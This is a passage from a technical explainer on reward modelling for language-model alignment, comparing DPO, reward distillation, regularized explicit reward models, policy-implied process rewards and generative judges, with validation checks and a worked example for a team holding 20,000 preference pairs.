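Noisy labels seem to favour distillation, but the evidence comes from labels noisier than human preference data is estimated to be. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels, DP3O's average win rate was 59.6%, ahead of iterative DPO at 54.4%. They had drawn the original labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, so about 30% already contradicted the true reward's ranking, and flipping raised that share to about 42%. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable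 Reward Model for LLMs*, put the noise in human preference data at around 20% to 30%, which is closer to the experiment without flipping, where iterative DPO won.

Distillation also helps when the preference data have a known skew. Fisch and colleagues trained on 30,000 pairs of Reddit summaries and varied how often the longer summary won, from 20% to 80% of the time. A separate reward model, which tended to score longer summaries higher, supplied the labels and evaluated the results. Reward distillation did significantly better than DPO when the longer summary won at most half the time, and also when it won much more often than the shorter one.

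When the data favoured short summaries, the best method used five reward models trained on subsets with different length preferences. The policy matched whichever model was closest to its own implied reward, and an extra penalty discouraged it from moving away from the reference policy. This worked because Fisch and colleagues knew which bias to vary. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model gave no improvement.

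On dialogue data without an added skew, a policy distilled from one reward model won 48.2% of its comparisons with DPO and lost the same share. A policy distilled from an ensemble won 49.7% and lost 46.9%. Gains this small give little reason to add a reward model.

### Explicit models that keep learning to write

An explicit model usually starts with a randomly initialized head, and training that head can distort the representations the network learned from predicting text. Yang and colleagues reduce this by keeping the unembedding matrix alongside the reward head and training both on the same hidden representations. The total loss is

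$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{text}},$$

where the simplest version of $\ell_{\text{text}}$ rewards the network for giving the preferred responses high probability.

The extra loss helped most when data was limited. With Gemma-2B trained on 40,000 pairs, it raised accuracy from 68.8% to 71.5% on held-out pairs from the same dataset, and from 70.3% to 78.7% on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With Mistral-7B, a model trained with the extra loss on 40,000 pairs scored 78.3% on RewardBench, compared with 76.3% for an ordinary model trained on 400,000.

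Freezing the representations instead gave 63.9% accuracy on held-out pairs, which was worse than ordinary training. Using the DPO loss as $\ell_{\text{text}}$ gave 71.6% on HHH-Alignment, a smaller improvement than raising the probability of the preferred responses. Raising that probability adds a generative objective to the discriminative reward loss, while DPO adds a second discriminative loss on the same labels. Yang and colleagues did not test paraphrases, so it is unclear whether their models are more robust to changes in wording specifically.

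### Policy-implied rewards for reasoning steps

A *process reward* scores each step of a solution as well as its final answer. An ordinary explicit model is poorly suited to this because its training covers only complete responses. *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an early 2024 post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, shows one such model scoring a sentence as words are added. "I love to" gets 2.17, "I love to walk" gets −0.39, and "I love to walk the dog" gets 2.31.

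A policy-implied reward is already a sum over tokens. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove that the partial sum has a meaning even before the policy reaches its optimum:

$$\sum_{i \leq t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{\leq t})}\, e^{r_{\text{implied}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

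The right-hand side has the same form as the token values $q^*$ described earlier, but it uses the model's own implied reward instead of the true one. A step's reward is the change in this value. In the earlier example, a step that cuts the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 1% lowers the value from 0.93 to 0.54, so its reward is −0.39. If the implied reward is wrong for complete solutions, the step rewards will carry the same error.

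The practical benefit is that the training data takes less computation to produce. Math-Shepherd, an earlier method, labels a step by sampling several continuations and checking how many reach the right answer. With ten steps and eight continuations each, it needs 80 extra solutions per problem. Yuan and colleagues used only eight complete solutions for each of 33,000 problems, labelled by their final answers. On MATH, a standard benchmark, their step rewards were better for choosing among sampled solutions than those from their own implementation of Math-Shepherd. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement.

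Dependence on wording may matter less here, because the training solutions came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the three models that wrote the test solutions. Yuan and colleagues also found that only the version that was worst at scoring got better at solving problems itself, so a team may want to use a strong scorer only for scoring and train a separate policy.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses these step rewards in reinforcement learning. Its method, PRIME, keeps training the implicit reward on the policy's new solutions, labelled only by whether the final answer is correct. The reward's training data therefore stays close to the policy's current output, which isn't possible with a fixed reward model. PRIME still needs a checker for the final answers, so it adds detail to checkable rewards rather than replacing them.

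*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the term "implicit" more broadly, for any method that infers step rewards without step labels, including methods that don't use a policy's log-ratios.

### Where generative reward models fit

A generative reward model is most useful when a team can describe a good answer in words but has few preference pairs. It can also serve as a judge that wasn't trained on the same data as the rewards being tested. Razin and colleagues found that it depends much less on a response's exact wording than a policy-implied reward does. But if it writes out its reasoning, it uses far more compute per response than a model that outputs one number.

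With enough preference pairs to train on, an explicit reward model may predict preferences more accurately than a small judge. Zhang and colleagues let a 7-billion-parameter language model define the true preferences, so the explicit model no longer had the correct form. It still predicted 82.4% of the choices correctly, while a 2-billion-parameter judge predicted 52.2% when prompted and 68.3% after training on the task. Stronger judges would presumably do better. In 2024, Interconnects forecast that generative reward models would become at least as good as scalar ones in the long term.

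When Zhang and colleagues used each model as the teacher in DP3O, the resulting policies beat the starting model in 77.1%, 70.4% and 74.8% of comparisons, respectively. Even a judge barely better than chance produced a policy that usually won, so beating the starting model is weak evidence that a reward is good.

### Checks before relying on a policy-implied reward

A team can run three checks before using a DPO policy's own reward to label data or select responses. All three should include the reference policy when calculating the reward. Yuan and colleagues dropped it with little loss on mathematics when they started from a model that already had preference training, but dropping it hurt performance considerably on RM-Bench.

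*Paraphrases and translations.* One test is to have a language model rewrite both responses in each held-out pair with as little shared wording as possible, then read a sample to confirm that the meaning survives. Because rewriting can also make the task harder, the policy-implied reward's accuracy should be compared with that of an explicit model on the same pairs. Rewriting only the preferred response is a harsher test, similar to the RewardBench mathematics problems on which the accuracy of policy-implied rewards fell to chance. Translations matter mainly if the policy will write in those languages.

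The reward can be checked on pairs of responses sampled from the latest version of the policy and labelled by people or a trusted judge. This is the most important check for iterative training, because these are the responses that the reward will rank. It needs repeating as the policy changes.

A best-of-N test selects the highest-reward response to each prompt from 1, 4, 16 and 64 samples, then has a judge that did not label the training data score the selections. If the reward rises with N while the judge's score levels off or falls, the test is selecting responses whose reward is too high. Tracking length also helps, since Chen and colleagues' uncorrected implied reward favoured much longer responses.

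Passing the last check doesn't guarantee that training will be safe. The KL divergence between best-of-N sampling and the original policy is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 3.2 for 64 samples. Song and colleagues' DPO policies reached divergences of 45 and 69, so training can move a policy into regions that best-of-N almost never samples.

### A team with 20,000 pairs

Suppose a team has 20,000 pairs of customer-support answers, mostly written by an older model. The team wants to train a policy to give shorter and less formal answers over several rounds. No program can check the answers.

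Many new answers will have the same content as the old ones in different words, which is where policy-implied rewards have done worst. The dataset is also fairly small, and explicit rewards have tended to do better with few pairs. The team should therefore plan on an explicit labeller trained with Yang and colleagues' text-generation loss. Yang and colleagues tested almost this situation, training 2B and 7B reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a separate 7B reward model that stood in for human judges. In best-of-N sampling with up to 405 responses, the regularized 7B model raised the true score by 1.5, while the ordinary one raised it by only 0.5. Under PPO, the true score soon began to fall with the ordinary models but continued to rise with the regularized ones.

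The team could set aside 2,000 pairs for testing, then train both a DPO policy and an explicit model on the other 18,000. Offline DPO costs little, and it provides a starting point for later rounds as well as a policy-implied reward to compare. Imagine that the checks give these accuracies:

| Test | Explicit | Policy-implied |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 held-out pairs | 72% | 72% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased | 69% | 62% |
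| 500 newly labelled pairs from the DPO policy | 68% | 63% |

If the two rewards disagree on a quarter of the pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1.1 points with 2,000 pairs and 2.2 points with 500. On that assumption, the gap on paraphrases is clear and the gap on new samples is fairly convincing. The held-out pairs alone would have suggested that the two rewards were equally good.

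The team should then run one round of iterative DPO with the explicit labeller, label another 500 pairs from the new policy, and repeat the checks before the next round. PPO would be worth trying only if the labeller stays accurate over several rounds. If the team can't sample new responses, it could use DP3O to apply the explicit model to the pairs it already has.

Different results would change the plan. If the policy-implied reward matched the explicit model on the policy's new samples, the team could use it as the labeller and would not need to maintain a second network. If the explicit model's accuracy on new samples fell close to 50%, the team should collect more labels before continuing, because iterative DPO got worse with every round when Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the labels.
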